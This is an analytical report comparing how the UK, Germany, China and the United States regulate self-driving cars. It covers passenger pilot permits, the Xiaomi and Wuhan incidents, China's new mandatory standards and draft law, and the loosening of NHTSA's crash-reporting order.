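In June 2025, the UK government decided to start passenger pilots before the full Act applies in late 2027. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said in the government's press release that Britain could not "afford to take a back seat on AI". The permit regulations took effect on 15 May 2026, and applications opened a week later.

A company that wants to run a pilot without a safety driver needs a vehicle special order, which exempts the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. Ministers must also list the vehicle as capable of driving itself. The company then needs a passenger permit, which requires the consent of the local taxi licensing authority or, for bus-like services in some areas, the authority that runs the bus network.

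| Safeguard | Pilots from 2026 | Once the full Act applies |
|---|---|---|
| Driving standard | Competent and careful driver, set in non-statutory guidance | The same threshold, through the Statement of Safety Principles required by the Act |
| Responsibility for driving | Conditions attached to the special order | An authorised company with continuing legal duties |
| Problems during a journey | The operator's systems, assessed for each pilot | A licensed operator |
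| Penalties | Loss of the order or permit | Also compliance notices and fines |
| Investigation of incidents | The company reports and cooperates | Also independent inspectors |

The pilot checks are demanding. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the guidance for applicants, says officials will audit the company's safety management, assess its safety case, and run spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. Remote staff may advise the vehicle but not drive it. The company must report serious incidents within 24 hours.

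Britain has therefore used exemptions very differently from the United States. NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption while stating that no performance requirements existed for the software that replaces the driver. British officials plan to assess the whole driving system before they exempt a car from the rule about leaving it unattended. According to the guidance, vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls are also unlikely to get approval under the current routes, so a Zoox would probably have to wait for approval.

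The missing parts of the Act still matter because fines and compliance notices would give officials milder options than withdrawing a pilot's permission. Withdrawal is a drastic response to a minor fault, and officials may hesitate to use it against a project that ministers have promoted. The guidance is also not binding and lets applicants propose equivalent ways of proving safety. This is sensible for a new technology, but it leaves much to the judgement of individual officials.

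Short permits partly make up for these gaps. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, although the maximum is five years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). Safety researcher Khastgir (2026) praised this phased approach because operators will have to be reassessed. A company that wants to renew its permit has a good reason to fix problems before it is ordered to.

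### What Britain has permitted so far

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 without using the new permits, and every car had a licensed driver. Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which legally require a driver ready to intervene. TfL's approval covered up to 15 vehicles for a year, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process.

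Companies have applied for more. In July techUK said that pilot applications were under consideration and predicted that driverless passenger services would reach London within the year. In mid-October the test cars there still had safety drivers. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) described overtaking one that had stopped in a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. Wolmar is a long-standing sceptic, and one incident proves little, but a car that blocks a narrow street causes problems for other road users even without a collision.

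London's authorities could delay the next step. TfL must consent before an operator can get a passenger permit for the capital, and by October it had not said when it would publish its criteria. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, has said services must support his transport strategy, which favours walking, cycling and public transport (OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*). The Transport Committee doubts that safety results from American cities will apply to London's streets. It also criticises the test vehicles for not being wheelchair-accessible, and wants the government to give TfL the power to license services itself.

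The transport department prefers national permits, which keep safety standards consistent and put the technical expertise in one place. Having one agency test the software makes sense because few councils could do it. But a single yes-or-no decision is a crude way for a city to manage congestion or accessibility, which depend on how a service develops after launch. Driverless delivery vehicles can block junctions just as taxis can, but *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* points out that TfL has no veto over them because they carry no passengers.

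From 7 January 2027, a stricter British rule will bar companies from using words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to market a vehicle to users unless ministers have listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. Wayve called its London launch the UK's first "autonomous ride-hailing service". Similar advertising could then be unlawful for a car that needs a driver. The rule should make it harder for companies to sell driver assistance as self-driving, a practice that can lead drivers to stop watching the road.

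### Did the wish to lead change the rules?

Before they drafted the 2021 Act, German ministers already wanted the country to lead in driverless cars, and they cited that ambition when they announced the law. The rhetoric probably helped the law pass quickly, but it explains the content less well. According to the explanatory memorandum, the ban on weighing personal characteristics came from the ethics commission's findings, and Germany's type approval system required detailed technical rules in any case.

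Other countries' decisions also suggest a modest effect. France adopted national rules in the same year, and the EU planned its own for July 2022. Germany would probably have passed some Level 4 law by then even if nobody had cared about being first. Its governing parties had also promised the law in their coalition agreement, and an unfinished bill would have lapsed after the September 2021 election.

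In Britain, six years passed between the start of the Law Commissions' review and the Act, although ministers claimed leadership throughout. The rhetoric did not make them skip the review, and the safety threshold became clearer as the bill went through Parliament. The rhetoric's main effect came in 2025, when ministers moved one date and gave leadership as a reason. Lobbying is the main alternative explanation, since Oxa had pressed for the change and Wayve and Uber also stood to gain from it. However, the companies used the leadership argument too.

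On paper, the early start kept the Act's driving standard, because the pilot guidance uses the same threshold. But it allowed pilots to begin before the Act's authorised companies, licensed operators and fines were in place. This made oversight looser than it would have been if pilots had waited until 2027, although no passenger appears to have been exposed to the difference yet.

Germany legislated first, but Britain set a higher standard. The German Act requires a vehicle to obey traffic law and avoid accidents but, unlike the British Act passed three years later, does not compare the vehicle with a careful human driver. British officials could base their pilot checks on a draft of the United Nations rules that did not exist when Germany passed its Act in 2021. The BMV described the German law as an interim solution until international rules arrived. At a February 2026 Bundestag hearing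 on amending the law, the KBA (2026) praised Germany's pioneering role and supported aligning German definitions with those used elsewhere.

The German law gave companies an early description of what they would have to prove, and it kept empty vehicles off public roads until an authority had examined them. Both benefits come from having a complete law, so a country can get them without being first.

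Slow deployment has so far done little harm to safety, because the fleets would have been small. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers cause one injury crash per million miles, that driverless cars cause half as many, and that each car covers 40,000 miles a year. Replacing the drivers of 15 London taxis would then prevent about one injury crash every three years. Replacing the drivers of 1,500 would prevent 30 a year, so delay does more harm as companies become able to supply more cars. If driverless cars instead crashed twice as often as human drivers, the larger fleet would cause 60 extra injury crashes a year.

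The drawbacks for passengers and companies are easier to see. People who cannot drive have had to wait for a service that might help them if the vehicles are accessible. British and German companies have had less chance to learn from running cars with no one at the wheel, which American and Chinese rivals have done for years. But both countries can study the mistakes that companies made elsewhere, such as driving into construction zones or blocking ambulances, and test for them before any car runs without a driver. The British guidance already requires operators to explain how emergency crews can stop, enter and move a vehicle.

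## Local pilots and central tightening in China

Germany and Britain passed national laws before companies could run driverless taxis, whereas China allowed the taxis first. Baidu began charging for driverless rides in 2022, but the national legislature did not consider a bill on driverless cars until August 2026. In the meantime, companies relied on city licences, and central ministries could act within weeks of a bad incident to stop cities from issuing new ones.

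### City licences and national approvals

National trial rules set the framework for testing, and cities choose the roads and issue the licences. The public security ministry, which runs the police, has an especially broad role. Xue and colleagues found that it managed road tests, assessed their safety, investigated crashes and judged who was liable.

Chinese cities license robotaxi companies in stages. In Shanghai, a company needs a permit for road tests, then one to carry passengers with a safety officer on board, and then one to run a fully commercial service. *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026), published by the Shanghai government, reports that the city licensed 932 vehicles from 41 companies in 2025, but only 192 of them, from 13 companies, had moved past road tests to licences for demonstration services. Those 192 vehicles completed about 556,000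 passenger orders. A company also needs new licences to enlarge its fleet or enter another city, so officials can limit its growth without restricting the cars it already has on the road.

To sell Level 3 cars to the public, a carmaker must instead get the industry ministry to approve each model. City officials who license robotaxis stand to gain a local industry, while the ministry would face criticism for a faulty model anywhere in the country. This may be one reason robotaxis have spread faster than Level 3 cars.

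### Wuhan, Shenzhen and Beijing

Wuhan competed on size, giving Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, an operating area of 3,000 square kilometres, the company's largest driverless zone in China. The Chinese financial technology site FintecDaily reported that each car there completed up to 20 rides a day on average and made a profit. But the scale also caused resentment, and in 2024 Wuhan residents protested that the cars would take taxi drivers' jobs, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The same report says regulators froze approvals for several months from late 2024 to calm the protesters, so the pause was not prompted by how the cars drove.

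Shenzhen competed by passing regulations, in force since August 2022, that cover everything from road tests to registration. They apply to conditional, highly and fully automated driving, roughly Levels 3 to 5. Ma (2022) reported in *Shenzhen eliminates human controls requirement for fully automated vehicles* that the regulations made Shenzhen the first Chinese city to allow fully autonomous cars without human controls to drive in certain areas. In the United States, Zoox did not get federal permission to charge for rides in such a car until 2026.

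In October 2025, Shenzhen's transport bureau proposed loosening the city's rules further, with lower barriers to road tests and more support for testing without anyone on board (Greg, 2025, *Shenzhen unveils new regulations to support fully driverless vehicle testing*). Weeks later, the robotaxi company Pony.ai began trials with a local partner and planned to expand citywide (TechNode, 2025).

On 25 May 2026, Shenzhen passed the first major revision of its regulations, which took effect on 1 July. The municipal government may now "orderly explore" citywide testing and demonstrations, as quoted by the news aggregator Coinlive, which allows officials to open more roads but does not require it. This wording is more cautious than the headline of Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026), which presented the change as opening the whole city. Some social media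 users also read it that way and worried about ride-hailing drivers' jobs.

Beijing also has local rules that allow driverless cars in limited places, and Pony.ai runs robotaxis there. The city has its own carmaker to promote, Beijing Automotive Group. When the industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models, it let each company use its model only in its home city, which is Beijing for Beijing Automotive Group and Chongqing for Changan Automobile.

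Competition between cities clearly widened the areas open to robotaxis and, in Shenzhen, made entry easier. It is much harder to tell whether competition also weakened safety checks, because the cities do not publish comparable crash figures.

### The Xiaomi crash

The event that changed national policy most was the crash of a privately owned Xiaomi SU7 electric car in Anhui province on 29 March 2025, which killed three university students. The driver had been using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system.

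According to Bloomberg's *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*, the system had been on for less than 20 minutes, and the car had already alerted the driver for apparently not holding the wheel. The car was travelling at about 116 km/h when it detected a lane closure for roadworks and sounded a warning. The driver took control, but the car hit a concrete barrier about a second later, Newswav reported.

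As in Tempe, the system relied on a human to step in when it could not handle a situation. But Uber's safety driver was a trained employee, whereas Xiaomi's drivers were ordinary customers. Carmakers were also using "smart driving" to sell cars, which made customers more likely to trust the system too much.

On 16 April, 18 days after the crash, the industry ministry summoned about 60 carmaker representatives to a closed meeting. It published a short statement afterwards, but most of the detailed restrictions are known from attendees and leaked minutes. Caixin's *State Reins In ‘Autonomous’ Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025) confirmed with two sources that the minutes were authentic.

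| Subject | What officials published | What accounts of the meeting add |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Companies must not exaggerate or make false claims about driver assistance | No terms such as "self-driving" or "autonomous driving" for Level 2 systems |
| Software updates | Guidelines of February 2025: companies must report updates first and get approval for major changes | No testing or updating of customers' cars without approval |
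| Customer trials | No specific rule | No test events with customers before a product is final |
| Using the system | Companies must be clearer about its limits and improve safety precautions | Encourage hands on the wheel; allow self-parking only with the driver in the car |

Some later reports made the restrictions sound more like published law than they were. *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025), by the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, announced a ban in its title but made clear in the text that it was relying on media reports of the meeting. Public beta testing means giving customers unfinished software and using their experience to improve it. Li Auto and Xpeng had invited thousands of users to such test drives, according to Bloomberg.

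Carmakers had good reason to comply even without a published ban, since the same ministry approves their models. But customers cannot check whether a company is breaking an unpublished rule, and a company that disagrees with the ministry's interpretation has no exact text to cite.

The crash also explains only part of the tightening. The guidelines on software updates came out in February, a month before it, because officials thought companies were using frequent updates as hasty fixes for defective products. Tesla paused a trial of its "Full Self-Driving" feature several days before the crash, and in March it changed the feature's Chinese name to one that means advanced driver assistance. On 14 April the police reminded carmakers of existing penalties for misleading advertising: fines of up to ten times the cost of an advert, and up to two years in prison for executives. Officials were already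 worried about the technology, but the crash probably made them act faster and go further on advertising and customer trials.

Officials presented the restrictions as compatible with their industrial goals. The ministry said it would enforce the update rules strictly and "promote the high quality development of smart cars". On this view, unsafe products would hold the industry back, so a government that wants to lead has a reason to be strict.

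### Mandatory standards and a slow start for Level 3

In September 2025 the ministry began to turn its warnings into rules by releasing a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. Cars would have to monitor the driver and be able to stop safely if the driver was inattentive, according to Caixin's *China Drafts Rule to Disable Assisted-Driving Systems for Inattentive Drivers* (2025). These requirements address the weakness seen in the Xiaomi crash more directly than advertising rules do, because they still work when a driver ignores every instruction.

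The government issued the final standard in July 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that stay in one lane, systems that change lanes, and navigation-assisted systems such as Xiaomi's. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists data recording and user training among the standard's requirements. About 70% of new passenger cars in China now have driver assistance of this kind, so the standard will affect far more people than any robotaxi rule.

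The ministry was even more cautious about Level 3, approving only two of nine applications in December 2025. The two models may drive themselves on designated stretches of highway but may not change lanes, and a human must take over at the end of each stretch. Newswav described the permission as further testing, not full commercial deployment. It also cited a New York Times report that several carmakers had already begun mass-producing cars with Level 3 hardware and would now have to sell them with Level 2 software.

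In 2020 Chinese planners aimed for mass production of Level 3 cars by 2025. The ministry missed that target, although the carmakers were ready to meet it. Analysts linked its caution to the Xiaomi crash, which is plausible, but China also had no mandatory safety standard or national traffic law for such cars, and either gap would have been a reason to wait.

China released the missing standard on 4 August 2026. Cars, buses and goods vehicles with Level 3 or 4 systems must meet it from 1 July 2027, though it does not cover automated parking. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that makers must manage safety throughout a product's life and test their systems in simulation, on test sites and on roads. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. These rules closely resemble the United Nations requirements of June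 2026, which China helped to write.

According to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026), the new mandatory standard replaces a 2024 standard that was only recommended, and it also covers remote assistance. This is an unusually clear case of a government that wants to lead in driverless cars adding a binding safety rule.

Standards still lag behind the software. Many companies now use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model turns sensor data into driving decisions, so engineers can't inspect each step separately. On 10 November 2026, a national standards committee opened consultation on six guidance documents about AI in vehicles, including one on testing these systems, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Comments are due by 10 December.

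### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, dozens of driverless Apollo Go cars stalled on Wuhan's roads, with estimates ranging from about 80 to more than 100. Some stopped on the city's ring roads, where drivers behind ran into them. According to an account on the Chinese news site ifeng 100 days later, one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, and neither the emergency button nor the screen phone in the car brought effective help. Traffic police had to step in.

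The police said nobody was hurt and a system failure was the probable cause. One passenger told a Chinese newspaper that customer service answered the emergency call within seconds and the door opened normally. According to ifeng, another passenger said the system kept cutting off the emergency call and it took more than 20 attempts to reach the company by phone.

According to ifeng, the cars stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers. If so, each car stopped where it was because its designers intended it to do so when something went wrong. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended this as a way of protecting passengers and compared it with Waymo's cars, which stopped during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Stopping may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but it is dangerous on a ring road, and it becomes a hazard for the whole city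 when a shared fault stops a hundred cars at once.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. On 14 April, officials from the industry, public security and transport ministries told cities to inspect their own trials and strengthen supervision, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

The national licence freeze is less certain. Bloomberg reported on 29 April, citing unnamed people, that China had stopped issuing Level 4 licences, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities. The ministries did not comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*). Pony.ai and WeRide, another robotaxi company, said their existing services were running normally.

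Both companies' fleets also kept growing. Caixin (2026) reported that Pony.ai had more than 1,700 robotaxis by 24 May, up 250 in two months, and that WeRide had about 1,000 by the end of April, up 200. A freeze could still have been in force, since the companies may have counted cars with earlier licences or cars abroad, but the growth suggests that it slowed the industry less than the headlines implied.

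Bloomberg's sources said that the national review ended in late June and that some cities then began issuing licences again. Momenta got one of the first, in Shenzhen, but only for tests. Tessier (2026) noted in *Robotaxis en Chine* that each city still had to do its own safety review before allowing new trials. Shenzhen had passed its more welcoming regulations during the freeze, so it was ready to attract companies as soon as the ministries let licensing resume.

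Apollo Go returned quietly to Wuhan. Residents began seeing its cars, some with safety drivers, in early July, and by early August they could order rides in three districts away from the busy centre. Users in Caidian, one of the three, complained that the app accepted orders but no car came.

### A national law for driverless cars

Until 2026 China regulated driverless cars through standards, ministry documents and city laws. Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) explains that this approach led to inconsistent decisions about who was responsible for crashes and made the rules hard to enforce on public roads. The Road Traffic Safety Law, in force since 2004, assumes that a human is always driving.

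On 25 August 2026 the national legislature began considering a draft revision of the road safety law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation. A manufacturer that argued the driving system was not involved would have to prove it. Companies would also have to distinguish clearly between self-driving and driver assistance, which would put part of the 2025 advertising policy into national law. The draft would also ban the sale of vehicles that fail mandatory national standards, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026).

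Under the bill, the person at the wheel of the Xiaomi car would still have been responsible for driving while the system was steering, because the bill treats a car using driver assistance as an ordinary car. For more automated cars, Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on the provisions, told Sixth Tone that the bill doesn't settle who is liable while control passes between human and system. Zheng also warned that carmakers could switch the system off or tamper with data after a crash to avoid liability, and wanted clearer rules on how long they must keep the data.

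These gaps matter because a handover may take only a second or two. If a Level 3 system gives up control just before an impact, the record of that moment, which the company holds, could determine whether the company or the driver is to blame.

### Does China lead because it regulates less?

Americans who want fewer rules often point to China's progress, as Loyola did in the Heritage Foundation's paper. The comparison is partly sound. Chinese cities opened large areas to driverless taxis years before a national law existed, and Shenzhen was early to accept cars without steering wheels. A company with a supportive city government could expand quickly.

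China still controlled driverless cars without a national law. A robotaxi company there needed licences for its vehicles, while Texas required no state permit for driverless cars until 2026, and Arizona still relies on a company's written statement. China will have binding national standards for Level 2, 3 and 4 systems by July 2027, whereas the United States has no federal standard for how a driving system performs.

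The American claim is weakest for Level 3 driving. Loyola saw Chinese carmakers' Level 3 permits as a threat to the American lead, but eight months later the ministry approved only two models, on very narrow terms. Some US states already allowed Level 3 driving.

Cheap cars and sensors and city governments that want the industry explain China's robotaxi fleets better than light regulation does. If an American government copied only China's early lack of legislation, it would not get the cheap cars or the officials who can stop new licences nationwide.

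The effect of leadership rhetoric differs by level of government. City officials who wanted to attract companies made entry easier and allowed larger operating areas. Officials in the central ministries wanted a world-class industry, but they restricted advertising, rejected most Level 3 applications and wrote binding standards. The clearest causes of this tightening were crashes, breakdowns and earlier worries about software updates. The ambition to lead may also have supported it, because a scandal at home would hurt companies trying to sell robotaxi services abroad.

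Competition with the United States may also have shortened the 2026 pause. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report, interpreted the return of licences as a sign that Beijing was again prioritising that competition. Officials did not give this reason, and the review had also finished, which is a simpler explanation.

### Fast decisions and missing explanations

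Central control let Chinese officials act quickly. The industry ministry met carmakers 18 days after the Xiaomi crash, and three ministries met city officials two weeks after the Wuhan stoppage. The version of the Level 3 and 4 standard that officials completed on 16 June also reflected the stoppage. According to the ifeng account, it required a car's on-board system to handle a lost connection instead of leaving it to remote staff.

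Fortune (2026) discussed the Chinese freeze alongside American failures, including Tesla robotaxis that hit fixed objects in Austin and a Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023. No American agency could have imposed quite the same freeze. NHTSA issues no operating licences to freeze, and California's freeway ban on Waymo applied only in that state.

A quick national freeze harms companies that did nothing wrong, because it stops them from expanding after a rival's cars break down. A short freeze can still be justified if all the fleets might share the fault, but officials cannot tell whether they do until they know the cause.

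The public does not know exactly what caused the Wuhan fault. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings and the repairs it had required. Five months later, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, although its cars were carrying passengers again. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, but any engineer can now read how Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian and check whether another company's cars would make the same mistake. Other Chinese companies may have received a private explanation of the Wuhan fault, but passengers, researchers and foreign regulators did not, even though Baidu began road tests in London in July.

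The published totals measure distance, so they don't show how much harm driverless cars have caused. China's industry ministry reported more than 220 million kilometres of testing on 57,000 kilometres of open roads, and Baidu reported more than 240 million driverless kilometres worldwide for Apollo Go alone. These totals evidently count different things. Companies must report crashes to the authorities, but outsiders see little of what they report.

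Censorship makes it even harder to judge safety from the news. Chinese newspapers did interview stranded passengers in Wuhan, and state media reported that fewer than half of 36 cars with Level 2 systems avoided a collision when approaching trucks at roadworks at night. But a hundred cars stopped on main roads are hard to hide. A minor crash known only to the company and the police is much easier to keep quiet, so a lack of reported crashes in a Chinese city is weak evidence that its robotaxis are safe.

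## What companies must report after a crash

Like China, the United States relies on companies to report their crashes, but it publishes most of what they report. NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since June 2021, covers crashes in which an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

Before the order, NHTSA relied mainly on general early-warning reports that carmakers filed each quarter. These reports did not identify which vehicles had the technology, and a carmaker could leave out even a fatal crash if nobody had yet blamed a defect, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). The order now covers 106 companies. AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, calls it the only federal mechanism of its kind in operation.

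### Three versions of the order

NHTSA has amended the order three times, but the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) only moved the paperwork to a new website. The table compares the three versions that differ in substance: the original *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). All deadlines run from when the company learns of the crash.

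| What happened | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Same | Five days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is involved | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Same | Five days, but only if a vehicle strikes that person |
| An air bag goes off | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days | Five days |
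| A vehicle needs towing | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days | Five days for automated driving systems; no report for driver assistance |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly report | Monthly report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |
| The company learns something new | Monthly update on any reported crash | Same | Monthly update on the more serious crashes, for nine listed items |
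| Nothing to report that month | Report saying so | Same | No report |

The 2023 version already eased some duties. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes it as a response to industry concerns. NHTSA gave companies more time to report crashes in which an air bag went off or a vehicle needed towing but nobody went to hospital. It also clarified that a system counted as "engaged" even if it had rejected the driver's attempt to switch it on. NHTSA made these changes under President Biden as ordinary adjustments, with no talk of a race.

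The 2025 version of the crash-reporting order was part of Duffy's April framework. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here's Why That Matters* reported that he spoke of "an innovation race with China" in the accompanying video. The law firm Sidley found the order's basic structure unchanged but its obligations significantly lighter.

Three hypothetical crashes show what changed. In the first, a robotaxi knocks a cyclist over on a Friday, and an ambulance takes her to hospital with a broken wrist. The company learns of the crash immediately. Under the first two versions, it would have had to report by Saturday and send an update ten days after the crash. Now it has until Wednesday to report and must send an update only if it learns something new and important.

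In the second crash, a motorist using driver assistance drifts into a motorway barrier. The car needs a tow, but no air bag goes off and nobody needs hospital treatment. The carmaker would have had one day to report this crash in 2021 and five days in 2023. Since June 2025, the carmaker would not have to report it, but a robotaxi company would still have to report the same crash within five days.

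In the third case, a robotaxi brakes sharply because a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, and the car behind runs into it. The damage comes to $800, and neither car hits the pedestrian. Under the 2021 and 2023 versions, the pedestrian was "involved" because she had influenced how the robotaxi drove, so the company had to report the crash within a day. The company no longer has to report it, because the damage is below $1,000 and the robotaxi did not strike anything. If the robotaxi had reversed into a parked car and done the same damage, the company would still have to report the crash.

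Press coverage of the 2025 version focused on crashes like the second one, because Tesla sells so many cars with driver assistance. But companies no longer have to report crashes like the third, which used to have the shortest deadline. A robotaxi that often brakes without good reason will cause collisions of this kind, even though the driver behind usually gets the blame. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA accepts that automated driving can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but responds that companies must still report the severe cases.

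### Do NHTSA's reasons hold up?

NHTSA's case against the one-day deadline is fairly strong. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, even though the agency often took several days to follow up. Companies also complained that early reports were more likely to contain mistakes. NHTSA still wants a report within five days because evidence may disappear after that.

The agency adds that most companies contact it directly after especially noteworthy crashes, without waiting for the deadline. This argument is weaker, because a company that calls voluntarily chooses what to mention, as Cruise did in 2023.

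NHTSA's reason for dropping minor crashes from the reporting rules is that, in its experience with thousands of reports, they rarely help investigators. It can still use complaints and news stories to find the exceptions. Michael Brooks, head of the Center for Auto Safety, replied that less severe crashes could be very important for spotting problems early. Both claims are plausible, since one scraped bumper reveals little but fifty at the same type of junction may reveal a fault before it kills someone. NHTSA could have tested the point by publishing how many of its investigations began with minor crashes, but it cited its general experience instead.

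NHTSA's decision to stop requiring tow-away reports for driver assistance is harder to defend. A car that needs towing has often hit something hard, and luck may decide whether anyone goes to hospital. NHTSA justifies treating the two technologies differently by pointing out that an automated driving system does all the driving. That is a good reason to require more from robotaxi companies, but it does not explain why carmakers should no longer spend two hours reporting a kind of crash they had to report in 2023.

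NHTSA estimates that one report takes two hours. It expects the whole industry to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down 39% from 31,319 under the previous version. Some of the fall comes from the amended rules. For example, dropping whole categories of paperwork saved 5,639 hours. But some comes from NHTSA's assumption that companies had become faster with practice.

The saving is small for an industry said to be racing China. NHTSA uses an average labour cost of about $126 an hour, so the 12,111 hours saved are worth roughly $1.5 million a year, or $14,000 for each company. The Special Competitive Studies Project estimated that an American robotaxi costs at least $90,000 more to build than a Chinese one, so the industry's annual saving would cover the difference for about 17 cars.

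Some of the changes did not reduce safety. When a robotaxi's maker, its operator and its software supplier all reported the same crash, NHTSA sometimes had to work out whether the reports described one crash or three. Now one company can report for all of them, unless another has different information. The monthly "nothing to report" form, which is no longer required, was also mostly a nuisance. It had one use, because a company that had overlooked a crash had to make a false statement in writing, where now it files nothing.

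### How the order survived

In December 2024 President-elect Trump's transition team wanted to abolish the reporting requirement. A document seen by Reuters called it a mandate for "excessive" data collection. A Trump adviser said such recommendations came from outsiders with no role in setting policy.

Tesla had the most to gain from the recommendation because it had reported more than 1,500 crashes, including 40 of the 45 fatal ones in the data up to mid-October 2024, and the reports had led to three investigations of the company. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on Trump's campaign, but Reuters could not establish whether he had any part in the recommendation. Other carmakers also disliked the order. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group that represents most of them but not Tesla, had called it burdensome.

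Tesla's complaint was partly justified. Its cars send it far more crash data than most rivals' cars send to their makers, so it learns of more crashes and has to report them. It also has more cars using driver assistance. MPR News (2025) gave both as possible reasons why Tesla accounted for more than four in five reported driver-assistance crashes. NHTSA warns against using the totals to compare companies.

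The administration kept the order but loosened it. Some crashes no longer needed a report, although the transportation department, according to Fortune, had said the change affected only paperwork and left the reporting requirement intact. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla could benefit most from new rules on reporting of self-driving car* (2025) identified Tesla as the company that could benefit most. But Tesla must still report every crash it learns of that involves a death, a hospital case or an air bag deployment, including those that caused it the most trouble.

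NHTSA has since resisted further loosening. In spring 2026 it asked for comments on extending its approval to collect the reports. One commenter wanted to remove driver assistance from the order entirely, but NHTSA refused, saying that driver-assistance reports had informed numerous investigations. It also refused the Alliance's request to count the five-day deadline in business days. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation before it expires in April 2028.

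Leadership rhetoric probably affected the timing and presentation of the 2025 amendment more than its content. Duffy spoke of China on the day he announced it, but NHTSA justified the individual changes in terms of staff time and useful data. Industry had been asking for longer deadlines since before 2023, and NHTSA had already granted some under a different president. Lobbying and the administration's general dislike of regulation explain the rest at least as well as rivalry with China.

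The framework Duffy announced has even helped protect reporting. NHTSA cited the framework's aim of replacing the patchwork of state rules as a reason to keep federal reporting requirements comprehensive, since states have less need to write their own if the federal ones are good enough.

### Crashes that companies do not hear about

A company has to report a crash only once it has "notice" of it. A lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a newspaper story counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. But the order does not require a company to look for crashes.

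On 24 February 2024 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system, hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the stationary car's driver. Eight days later another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles in a Philadelphia work zone at 72 mph, killing two people. Neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

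Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash when federal investigators contacted it a month after that crash. Ford's cars were already sending it data on how the system performed, but Ford had not designed the data feed to detect crashes, and it left out air bag deployments, for instance. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably understates the extent of driver-assistance crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, cited Ford's late discovery of the two crashes to argue for a stricter duty.

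The notice rule rewards carmakers for knowing less about their crashes. A company whose cars have good crash detection will have more crashes to report, and will look worse in the press, than one that waits for customers to complain. This supports Tesla's claim that the order is unfair, but it doesn't justify Tesla's proposal to abolish the reports, which would treat companies equally but leave NHTSA without reports from any of them. The NTSB instead recommended requiring new cars with driver assistance to notify their maker automatically of reportable crashes, which would bring the other companies up to Tesla's standard.

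Consumer Reports proposed that any company technically able to receive crash data should have to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept the definition of notice unchanged, noting that it already covers information from any source. This does not answer the objection, which concerns information that never reaches the company. The 2025 amendment therefore reduced reporting without making it fairer.

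The public sees less than NHTSA does. Each month the agency publishes downloadable files giving the company, model, month and circumstances of each crash. Companies may ask it to withhold three items as business secrets: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of what happened, which is usually the most informative of the three. Consumer Reports criticised the 2025 version of the reporting rules for missing a chance to address underreporting. Its 2026 comments added that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

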